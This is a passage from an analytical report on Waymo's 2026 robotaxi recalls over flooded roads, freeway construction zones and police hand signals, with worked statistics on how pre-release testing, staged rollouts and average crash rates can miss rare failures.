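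Replaying recordings in which the older software had correctly waited for a school bus would have been a good way to find the August 2025 fault, because the new software would not have waited. It would have helped much less with the older violations in Atlanta, where the existing software was already passing buses. Finding those required recordings of the failures themselves, labelled by someone who knew the law. To catch the kind of error made in Novi, Waymo could have tested its agents by showing them clips of buses with the signals on and off, on the same screen they use at work, and counting the wrong answers.

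## Emergency scenes, closed lanes and flooded roads

In 2026 Waymo filed four recalls because its robotaxis had driven where they should not have. One drove into flood water, others entered closed freeway lanes, and one moved into a junction where a police officer had told it to stop. Closed lanes and emergency scenes have no single signal like a school bus's lights and stop arm, so the car has to work out the rule from several cues at once.

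### Signals that work as a group

A car can steer round a single traffic cone, but it must not cross the line marked by a row of them. The US federal Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices advises that the gap between cones along a closed lane, in feet, should be no more than twice the speed limit in mph. On a 65 mph road that allows gaps of 130 feet (40 metres), more than eight car lengths. Software that detected every cone but treated each as a separate obstacle could therefore steer the car between them.

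The same applies to other things that crews and police use to redirect traffic:

| What the sensors register | Meaning by itself | Meaning in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Cones 40 metres apart | Small obstacles with wide gaps | Edge of a closed lane |
| Fire hose across the road | A low bump | Water supply that no car may cut off |
| Flares on the road | Small, bright lights | Drivers must leave this lane |
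| Smooth water over the lane | A flat surface | Road of unknown depth |
| Person with a raised hand | A pedestrian standing still | An order that overrides a green light |
| Two patrol cars weaving between lanes | Slow cars with gaps beside them | No one may pass |

A fire hose might also get a low damage score because driving over it barely harms the car, but doing so can interrupt firefighters' water supply.

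A single clue is seldom enough to show that a lane is closed, because crews leave cones behind and signs stay up after the work ends. Suppose that one lane in 1,000 is closed, and that a cone on the lane line is 20 times as likely beside a closed lane as beside an open one. Detecting the cone raises the chance of a closure only to about 2%. Also detecting a closure sign, which is 10 times as likely at a real closure, raises it to 17%, and adding a flashing arrow board, which is 30 times as likely, raises it to 86%. These figures are invented and assume that the clues are independent. If crews tend to leave cones and signs behind together, seeing both is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

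### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). This happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, and no one was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026).

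The software flagged the danger but responded wrongly. Waymo says it slowed the car but did not stop it on higher-speed roads. Slowing is a sensible first step because it gives the sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. A car needs about 53 metres to stop gently from 40 mph, but only 13 from 20 mph. The car still has to stop if it cannot tell how deep the water is by the time it gets there.

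The depth of water on a road is hard to measure from a moving car, because a camera captures little more than the surface and a lidar pulse may bounce off it at a shallow angle and never return. A car with an accurate map of the road's height could estimate the depth. Still water is level, so the depth at any point equals the height of the road at the water's edge minus its height at that point. If the road drops 1.5 metres in every 100, the water is 30 centimetres (about 12 inches) deep 20 metres beyond the edge. According to the US National Weather Service, 12 inches of rushing water can carry away most cars. The estimate would be wrong if the flood had washed the road away.

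Waymo does not explain why the defect was limited to higher-speed roads. Its developers may have made the cars less likely to stop there because stopping in a fast lane for a harmless puddle risks a rear-end collision. Ford gave a similar reason for ignoring stationary objects at motorway speed.

On the day of the event, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to restrict its cars at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) dates Waymo's report to 1 May, the deadline. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy and was still developing the final one.

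In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The article does not give the dates of these events or the speed limits of the streets. The restriction may have failed to keep cars off flooded fast roads after 20 April, or the recall may have defined the problem too narrowly by leaving out slower streets.

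### Ramp signs in Phoenix, cones in the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix and into a construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the zones as pre-planned, so a map could in principle have included them. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures.

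Despite those measures, on 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 1 June the Safety Board asked for more information on how the cars performed around construction zones, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo reported the recall on 12 June, according to NHTSA (2026), and amended the filing on 2 July.

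Elliot Slade was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when his Waymo drove through a construction zone and police chased it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* quotes him as saying the lanes were merging, there were construction signs and lights, and the car "sped up". The car later left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. His account may describe one of the seven entries of 18 May, and it fits Waymo's description of cars that entered such zones and drove "at speed".

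Waymo says its cars entered the construction zones because the software failed to recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. It does not name those hazards, but in a merge like the one Slade described, the hazard could have been another car moving into the Waymo's lane.

An invented example shows how the two faults combine. Suppose the planner compares the cost of staying in an open lane beside a merging lorry with the cost of moving into a lane that may be closed. It multiplies the penalty for driving in a closed lane by its confidence that the lane is closed:

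| Confidence that the lane is closed | Penalty for a closed lane | Cost of entering | Cost of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 70 | Stay |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 70 | Enter |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 70 | Stay |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 70 | Enter |

Doubling the penalty corrects the choice in the second case but not in the last, where the software has barely recognised the closure. An unlimited penalty would keep a car out of a closed lane even when it has to enter, for instance to avoid a crash or follow police directions.

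Waymo's new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when the car may already be in a zone, which helps even if the first two changes fail. Slowing from 65 to 45 mph cuts the braking distance by about half. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a zone, and improved how the software responds to emergency vehicles there. The company began installing the software on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

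### Thirteen entries, few closures

Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and all seven in the Bay Area happened on another. Waymos on the same route run similar software and are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. The thirteen entries may therefore represent only three or four closures, and treating them as independent failures would overestimate how many different situations the software had failed in.

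This clustering is bad for safety because several cars can enter the same closure, but it also makes the later entries easier to prevent. If cars reach a closed ramp ten minutes apart and the company blocks the ramp in its maps within ten minutes of the first entry, only the first car goes in. Waymo has not published the times of the entries or when its staff first noticed them, so outsiders cannot judge whether it could have prevented any of them this way.

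### After the June software

Waymo's next recall over closed lanes, 26E-086, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. Waymo called the circumstances unusual and said there had been no collisions or injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

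Two of the episodes became public at the time. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The patrol was running a traffic break, which Hogan calls a rolling road block in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Officers drive slowly across the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, usually so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. Rivers reports that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that too. A planner that treats each patrol car as a slow vehicle could use the shoulder to overtake.

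If these four cars are among the eight incidents, the other four since 1 October drew less attention. Waymo's cars were still driving on freeways three days after the traffic break, and the three entries on 9 November came after video of it had begun to circulate. In April and May, the company had restricted its cars within about a day of its largest cluster of entries.

Freeway service had resumed 14 weeks before 1 October. At eleven incidents per 40 days, about 27 would have happened in those weeks, but the recall lists none. Clustering reduces the number of independent events, but probably not enough for chance to explain such a long gap. Something may have changed around the start of October, such as a software regression or an expansion of freeway driving. The November recall also covers Waymo's sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth, so newer cars may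 account for some of the incidents. Or Waymo may have counted incidents only from 1 October. Public accounts of the recall do not establish which explanation is correct.

Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering these lanes is safe. Even if nearly one entry in four led to a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in eleven. The real rate is probably much lower, but eleven entries are too few to establish that. People work on foot in these lanes, so a single collision could kill someone.

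### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted two of the permits Waymo needs to run robotaxis in the state, one for passenger service and one for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV said the cars' "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made their driverless operation on freeways an imminent hazard. The Straits Times reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman linked the November incidents to those of 18 May.

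The ban remains until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. The department will look for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It also said that the new incidents came after Waymo took corrective measures following those in May. Waymo may find it harder to convince the department that its next repair is sufficient, because it has already said that of an earlier one. The department has not published a pass mark, such as the number of closures the cars must handle without an error.

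Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets, which include Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), this was the company's second freeway pause since it launched the service in 2025, after the one in May. Waymo's recall filing also lists the April restriction but does not specify where it applied. Waymo's cars, more than 1,000 of them in Los Angeles alone, kept driving on city streets. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane recall, and its freeway service was still suspended.

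### An officer out of sight

Waymo filed recall 26E-087 on 19 November, the same day as 26E-086. It concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an AutoSpies news item based on the filing, reports that on 8 May 2026 a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

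The car recognised and obeyed the gesture, but evidently stopped following the order when it lost sight of the officer. A robotaxi already needs to remember hidden objects, as the Cruise car did with the front of the bus. This car also had to remember an instruction, which stays in force until the officer changes it or leaves.

How long the software should remember an officer's instruction depends on how often instructions change. A 12-metre bus passing at 10 mph hides a standing officer for about three seconds. If officers switch the flow every 30 seconds on average, the chance that the order changed in that time is about 10%. The movement of the traffic that hid the officer also suggested that the officer was letting the cross street go. Waiting for another gesture would have taken a few seconds. The software also needs a way to end the wait if the officer has left, or the car might stand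 at the junction indefinitely.

A crash report in NHTSA's data may describe the same event. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account of a collision in Austin at 10:01 a.m. on an undisclosed day in May. The Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, then moved in after the cross traffic cleared. A passenger car entered on an officer's instruction and the two collided, with the Waymo travelling at 8 mph. Tow trucks removed both cars, and Waymo reported no injuries. The month and setting match, but the link is uncertain without the exact date.

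If it is the same crash, Waymo reported that officers were directing traffic but left out the most important facts, that one of them had told its car to stop and that the car had lost sight of him. Readers of the crash data in June would have seen only a low-speed collision at a busy junction. They could not have learned the cause until the recall, six months after the crash.

Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 13 days before the recall. AutoSpies attributes the timing of the recall filing partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. No account of the recall mentions a temporary restriction in the four months before the update. Such a restriction would probably have been hard to design, since an officer can start directing traffic at almost any junction at short notice.

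### NHTSA's letter to developers

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless systems that the agency had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (NHTSA, 2026). It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

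Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". ISO 21448, an international standard for vehicle safety, uses the same term for a hazard that comes from the limits of a design when no part has broken. A developer that accepted the description could not dismiss such an event as a software glitch and would have to treat emergency scenes as something its system should have been able to handle.

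His claim about rarity is easy to defend for a large fleet. Waymo has recently averaged 12 million driverless miles a month, so if its cars met an active emergency scene once every 10,000 miles, they would meet 1,200 a month, or about 40 a day. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one a year and might think of it as unusual. But emergency scenes differ greatly, so a developer could have plenty of examples overall and few of any particular arrangement, such as a hose across a side street at night.

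The evidence for the pattern is harder to assess because NHTSA's letter doesn't give the number of incidents, the rate per encounter or the companies' names. Popa (2026), in *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, notes that the letter also specifies no penalties. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) connects the letter with several high-profile incidents involving Waymos and first responders. Teslas on Autopilot had also hit vehicles at emergency scenes, but their drivers were responsible for stopping.

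NHTSA told developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately. It promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions, and to keep using its enforcement powers against companies that do not address significant safety concerns. The press release accompanying the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, says the agency had begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles and its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

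NHTSA does not appear to have published what companies proposed at the meetings or whether it was satisfied. Waymo's hand-signal update began two months after the letter, but the crash that led to the update happened two months before the letter. The improved response to emergency vehicles in construction zones was already in the June software, so it cannot have resulted from the letter. The attempt to pass the patrol cars on Interstate 280 came four months after NHTSA told developers to prioritize first responders.

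### New software or narrower limits

The four recalls differ in how Waymo tried to remove the danger:

| Recall | Limits on where or when the cars drive | New software |
|---|---|---|
| 26E-026, flooded roads | Weather rules and map changes, same day | Final remedy still in development when Waymo filed |
| 26E-035, construction zones | Freeway restrictions in April and May | Installed 16 to 29 June |
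| 26E-086, closed lanes | Freeway driving suspended | In development on 30 November |
| 26E-087, officers directing traffic | None reported | Installed mid-September to 6 November |

Restricting where or when cars drive works quickly because the software doesn't have to learn anything new. A car kept off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if it recognises cones badly. But a restriction only works if the company can predict where or when the danger will arise, as it can for freeway closures and, less reliably, for floods. This is harder for officers and fire engines, which, like chains and buses, can turn up on any street.

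Restrictions need their own tests, which have little to do with perception. The developer has to check how many past floods the weather rule would have caught and how much service it would have cancelled unnecessarily. Suppose fast roads flood in one hour of service in 1,000, and a rule that catches 95% of those hours applies in 5% of all hours. The company would lose about 50 hours of service for each flooded hour, and its cars would still meet one flood in 20, so their own response to water matters too.

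Keeping cars off freeways also reduces test data, because they no longer encounter closures there. Waymo can partly avoid this in California, where the ban applies only to driverless cars and the company says it will continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. As with driver assistance, engineers would have to replay each takeover by a specialist to find out whether the car would otherwise have entered the closed area.

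New software can restore the service, but it needs stronger evidence. Replaying the thirteen entries from April and May would show whether the June software stays out of those closures. This would be weak evidence about other closures, especially if the thirteen entries came from only a few sites. To be 95% confident that a car enters fewer than one closure in 100, a developer would need about 300 different closures without an entry. The closures need to differ because sending 300 cars past the same ramp mostly repeats one test.

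Each test would also have to check whether the car crossed the boundary. All eleven entries in the November recall would pass a test that checked only for collisions, and a car that drove between two cones without touching them would pass a test of cone avoidance. But software that avoided every lane with a stray cone would make sudden lane changes in fast traffic, which is presumably part of why Waymo weighed closures against other hazards.

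Waymo told Reuters in June that it had found an area for improvement and voluntarily restricted freeway driving, which its filing supports. It also says that its cars are involved in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, 95% fewer by its own figure as Rivers reports it. As with chains and gates, that figure gives almost no information about how the cars handle closed lanes, but it matters to the choice of remedy. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than ordinary roads, so a restriction may send passengers along streets with more junctions and pedestrians, or into cars with human drivers. Outsiders cannot calculate whether the suspension makes travel safer overall without knowing how often Waymo's cars entered closed lanes and the expected harm from each entry.

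## What testing before release could have caught

In May 2025 Waymo published its criteria for deciding whether new software may carry passengers without a driver. The criteria nominally cover most of the ways its cars have failed, including around school buses and closed lanes. Waymo has not published the scores a release must reach, so outsiders cannot tell how strict the tests are.

### Waymo's criteria for a release

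Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria. Some have little to do with objects on the road, such as cybersecurity. Five bear directly on rare object types:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Failures it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Score in each group of simulated conflicts, against an attentive human driver | A bus that brakes in front of the car |
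| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles by severity, against human drivers and earlier releases | Poles and gates |
| Rules of the road | Minimum scores for groups of scenarios, and success rates per mile or per encounter for priority rules | School buses, closed lanes, officers' signals |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | People working in a closed lane |
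| Conservative severity estimates | Worst plausible outcome of each known bug | A chain that pulls down a road sign |

The last column is an inference, because the most specific road users listed in the criteria are vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists, and riders of scooters and motorcycles. The criteria do not include animals.

Each criterion has an owner inside Waymo who writes a report on the candidate release. A committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. The board weighs the criteria together, with none formally ranked above the others, so a poor score on one does not automatically block a release. But a single event can block a release, and according to the paper this has happened.

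Favarò and colleagues left out all targets because they think industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. Waymo (2025) said the paper shared more detail about safety processes than any company in the field had before, but a reader still can't tell whether a release that stops correctly for 99% of school buses would pass.

Waymo's rule on success per encounter is close to the test that should have exposed the school bus fault, and Waymo published it three months before the release that introduced the fault. The priority rules may not have covered school buses, or the test cases may have lacked the situation that triggered the fault. The cars may also have scored well enough to pass. If they failed at one stopped bus in 1,400, as the citations suggest, their success rate was 99.93%, which would clear a 99.9% target.

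### Test tracks, simulation and scores by group

Waymo had described its collision avoidance tests in more detail three years earlier, in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). Engineers first collect dangerous situations from records of human crashes and near-crashes, from Waymo's own test driving, and from experts who know the car and the area. They stage many of these on a closed track and record the sensor data. They then run new software on the recordings in simulation to test it on realistic, noisy data. If a situation is too difficult to stage, a model of the sensors generates the data instead. Engineers use further runs on the track to check that the simulation predicts the real car's behaviour. The evaluation takes several weeks for each software candidate.

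Waymo compares the result with a model of a human driver who is never impaired or distracted, a much stricter standard than the average driver. The model also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, which no person can do. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes where the model had to respond to someone else's mistake, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

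Kusano and colleagues also accept that good overall results can hide poor results in particular kinds of collision or with particular road users. Waymo therefore groups the scenarios by type of conflict and by the other party involved, and sets a minimum score for each group.

A group's score can still hide poor results on a rare object type. Suppose one group has 200 scenarios in which the vehicle ahead brakes, and five of those involve an articulated bus. Each scenario adds one point if the software does better than the model driver and subtracts one if it does worse. If the software does worse in all five bus scenarios, better in 20 others and equally well in the rest, the group scores 15 points. The poor results with buses would show up only if buses had their own group.

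The method also covers only conflicts that another road user starts. It excludes poles and chains, which do nothing surprising, however finely Waymo divides the groups. The model driver would be little help with them anyway, because it represents how quickly an attentive person reacts and how well they manoeuvre, while avoiding a chain at 4 mph depends more on recognising it than on reacting quickly.

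In the 2022 paper, the operational design domain for Waymo's robotaxi service excluded car parks in densely populated urban areas. In March 2023, a Waymo car ran into a chain while leaving a San Francisco car park. If Waymo had added such car parks in the meantime, it could have predicted that its cars would encounter gates and chains there, and these were obvious test cases to run first.

### What a staged rollout can catch

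When Waymo approves a release, it also decides how to deploy it. The company installs new software on part of the fleet first, with extra monitoring, and follows a plan for each city. It caps the total mileage and divides those miles among cities based on how well it understands each one.

The caps limit the harm from an unknown weakness, because the number of incidents grows with the miles driven. A staged rollout is less effective at finding a rare weakness. If 5% of the fleet drove with the new software for a week, those cars would cover about 140,000 miles, based on Waymo's recent average of 12 million miles a month. A failure that happens once every 3 million miles, as the collisions with barriers did, would have about a 5% chance of occurring in those miles. Even if the whole fleet ran the software for a week, the chance would be only about 60%.

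The school bus fault got through this stage, and its first known event came only after most of the fleet had received the faulty release. Replaying recorded encounters is a better way to find this kind of failure.

### What other companies publish

BMW's approach for a Level 3 system that drives in traffic jams rests on average risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets the condition

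*k* × *λ*(system) < *λ*(human)

for each level of injury, where *λ* is the frequency of such injuries and *k* is a factor that determines how much safer than human drivers the system must be. Collisions that other road users cause and that the system could not have prevented don't count. The frequency covers all situations together, so a system could fail every time it met one type of object and still satisfy the condition, provided that the type was rare enough.

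Aurora and Gatik, which develop driverless lorries, have published outlines of their safety arguments. Tesla has publicly defended Autopilot by citing crashes per mile, which is an average.

Waymo comes closest to reporting results by object type. Its safety page lists separate crash figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but not for poles, gates, buses or animals, and all of these come from cars already in service. Its 2022 paper presents pre-release results, but only for conflicts that other road users start.

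European approval rules do not clearly require more. *UN Regulation 157* and the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as the baseline for acceptable risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds it unclear how a developer could, in practice, account for anything beyond net accident statistics.

### Searching for rare cases

A large fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so developers use software to search it. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this to build a public dataset. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic rules picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original mileage. At the same rates, reviewers of a fleet that drives 12 million miles a month would check about 13,000 miles and keep about 3,900 miles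 of rare driving.

The rules sort the scenes into eleven categories, including one for debris, animals and flooded roads, one for emergency vehicles that block the road, and one for construction, which includes uniformed people directing traffic. Waymo published this list in October 2025, about six months before one of its cars drove into flood water and seven months before another moved off against an officer's instruction. The company had therefore anticipated both kinds of situation and had software to search for them. The dataset does not show how well Waymo's robotaxis handled these scenes.

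The search rules depend on labels that Waymo's software attaches automatically when it detects and tracks objects, so a chain that the software missed would have no label to search for. Waymo partly addresses this by using Gemini, Google's language model, to look for scenes with particular objects, but someone has to think of the object first.

The public dataset contains 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each. Experts rate three possible paths from 0 to 10 for a critical moment in a scene, normally deducting two points for a safety or legal violation and one for a lesser fault. A program receives the rating of the path it matches best, reduced the further it departs from that path, but never less than 4. Suppose a program scores 8 in 95% of the scenes and 4 in the rest because it can't handle emergency vehicles. Its average is 7.8, only 0.2 lower than if it had scored 8 in every scene. The published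 methods that Xu and colleagues compare range from about 7.5 to 8.0, so a total failure on one type of object could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary differences between them.

Each scene has a category label, so each category can be scored separately. However, Waymo has released expert ratings for only 479 scenes, or about 44 per category if they are evenly spread, which is too few for a precise score.

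The scenes in a test set depend on how its developers define "rare". *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 scenes of nine seconds each. The researchers selected some for road closures, accidents, construction or bad weather. For others, they counted what is common in an older dataset, nuScenes, and treated anything outside the most frequent 80% as rare. This rule makes overtaking rare, and also night driving, because 88% of nuScenes scenes were filmed in daylight. A good score on such a set is useful, but it does not show that a car can handle a chain or a stop arm.

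Simulation can turn one recorded encounter with a fire engine into many by changing the speeds, distances and timing. Five such quantities with ten values each give 100,000 variants. But all of them contain the same fire engine, so they test the car's planning much more thoroughly than its ability to recognise fire engines. Simulated sensor data could also hide detection failures. If the simulator represents a chain as a solid bar, the simulated lidar will detect it every time, even if the real lidar could miss a real chain.

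### Tests with unusual targets

The clearest public comparison between common and less common objects comes from production cars. In a study that IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) describes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and Transport Canada drove five 2021–22 models, from Acura, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, towards 19 kinds of vehicle or dummy target at 31, 37 and 44 mph. They recorded whether the car warned of a collision:

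| Target | Trials with a warning |
|---|---|
| Standard dummy car | About 9 in 10 |
| School bus, fire engine, tractor-trailer, dry van trailer | Fewer than 8 in 10 |
| Two dummy motorcycles | About 7 in 10 |

All five models had earned the institute's top rating in an earlier test that used only a dummy car, at 12 and 25 mph. Warning a driver in time is different from braking automatically, and these systems are simpler than a robotaxi's.

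A second IIHS study found a similar gap in more than 160,000 real crashes. Warning and emergency braking systems reduced rear-end crashes into other passenger vehicles by 53%, into medium or heavy trucks by 38% and into motorcycles by 41%. Because passenger vehicles are the struck vehicles in 97% of rear-end crashes, the reduction across all three types is still between 52% and 53%. But trucks and motorcycles are the struck vehicles in about 43% of fatal crashes in which a passenger vehicle rear-ends another vehicle, so an average weighted by deaths would show a noticeably smaller reduction than one weighted by crashes.

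IIHS then changed its ratings. The new test uses a dummy car, a dummy motorcycle and a real semitrailer, at 31, 37 and 43 mph. According to *New IIHS Crash-Prevention Test Shows Gaps in Active Safety for Small SUVs*, the car and motorcycle stand either in the centre of the lane or to one side. The trailer is always in the centre, and the trailer trials check only whether the warning comes early enough, because the driver steers away before hitting it.

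IIHS reported that in the first round, the Honda CR-V stopped or nearly stopped for the dummy car at every speed but did not slow consistently for the motorcycle at 43 mph. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* reports that in a later round, every model rated poor hit a centred motorcycle at 31 mph, the slowest speed tested. These models included the Audi Q7 and the Nissan Altima, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS Test Shows Automakers Making Strides on Front Crash Prevention* (2025).

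According to IIHS, more than 70% of the 85 models tested from 2025 earned an acceptable or good rating, as have more than 77% of those tested so far from 2026. Manufacturers were already improving their systems, but a public score for motorcycles probably gave them a reason to work on that weakness. The new rating does not cover school buses or fire engines, although the 2023 study found that systems were weak on both.

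Clothing can matter as much as the type of road user. Spivey (2024) tested pedestrian braking in a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 25 mph. An adult-sized dummy crossed the road wearing black, white, a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show its limbs moving. Each test used one of three levels of light from towers, the lowest being none.

Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that the Honda CR-V hit a pedestrian dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester hit it only once. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips, which are meant to make people easier to notice. Road workers wear similar strips, and tests using only a dummy in ordinary clothes would not have revealed the problem.

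Such tests also help explain why pedestrian emergency braking has a negligible effect on dark roads, even though it reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports both findings. Its tests covered only three models, and the Forester's result shows that this kind of technology can avoid the failure.

### Averages against single types

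Developers have strong evidence in their favor from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries was 95% lower.

The latest peer-reviewed version of this comparison appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's own researchers carried it out, and the company says it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. Waymo also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes, so others can repeat the calculation. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where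 Waymo's cars entered closed lanes.

Single-vehicle crashes are especially relevant to rare objects because they would normally include any injury from hitting a pole, a gate or an animal. Waymo had two single-vehicle crashes with injuries, compared with about 72 expected for human drivers over the same distance. It had no single-vehicle crashes in which an air bag deployed, compared with 54 expected. Waymo's failures with fixed objects have therefore caused very few injuries so far.

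Developers say that no list of dangers can be complete. Kusano and colleagues describe the number of situations a robotaxi may face as potentially infinite. Under its criterion for severe crashes, Waymo therefore tracks how often engineers discover new dangerous situations. If discoveries are becoming rarer, the list probably covers more of what matters, though nobody can prove that it covers everything.

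Critics such as Philip Koopman reply that a lower average does not excuse a car for driving into a utility pole. The average also doesn't show how much results vary by type of crash. In Waymo's own figures, injury crashes fell by 82% overall, but those in which one vehicle runs into the back of another fell by only 48%. These rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Many of them may be other drivers hitting a Waymo, because the figures ignore fault.

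Another argument is that several of the objects were foreseeable. A Volvo engineer had mentioned around 2013 that kangaroos jump, Uber's operators had encountered people crossing between junctions, and every US state has a law on school buses. Nobody can list every danger, which is a good reason not to claim that testing proves a car safe, but it does not explain why a developer would fail to test a danger already on its list.

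The two sides agree more than they seem to, because Waymo accepts in its papers that an average is not enough and describes minimum scores for groups. They still disagree about how narrow the groups should be and whether failure in one should stop a release.

How strictly to test before release should depend on how much harm a delay would do. If Waymo suspended its whole service for a month and its passengers rode with average human drivers instead, the difference in crash rates would lead to about 37 more injury crashes. But if it held back a single update, the previous version would keep driving. If that update would have prevented 5% of Waymo's injury crashes, a month's delay would lead to about 0.4 more injury crashes on average. Strict tests of narrow slices therefore do little harm when they delay an update with a regression such as the school bus fault, provided that the older software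 handles the slice better. The harm is greater when no version can handle the object, because the company must then restrict the service or accept the risk.

Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is a good argument against waiting for perfect cars, but it has little bearing on whether to postpone one update.

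### The missing exposure data

Weighing a rare failure against an average requires knowing how often the car meets the object. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) sets out the standard calculation, which multiplies how often each type of scenario occurs by the chance of a crash and by the harm the crash would do, then adds up the results.

An invented example shows what happens when the first number is missing. Suppose a new release has a 1% chance of injuring someone each time it meets a certain object, and otherwise has Waymo's actual injury crash rate. The fleet drives 12 million miles a month:

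| Miles between encounters | Encounters a month | Extra injury crashes a month | Injury crash rate against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12,000 | 120 | 2.8 times as high |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 12 | 56% lower |
| 100,000 | 120 | 1.2 | 80% lower |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 0.1 | 82% lower |

The same dangerous fault would be obvious from the crash count in the first row but undetectable in the last. In the third row, the fleet would have about nine injury crashes in a month instead of eight, and the company would be unlikely to notice because chance alone could produce anything from about three to 14. Critics are right that the fault could persist unnoticed despite a good average. Developers could reply that in the last row it injures about one person a year, and that engineers might save more people by working on something else. Neither side can show which row applies to a particular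 object without counting how often cars encounter it.

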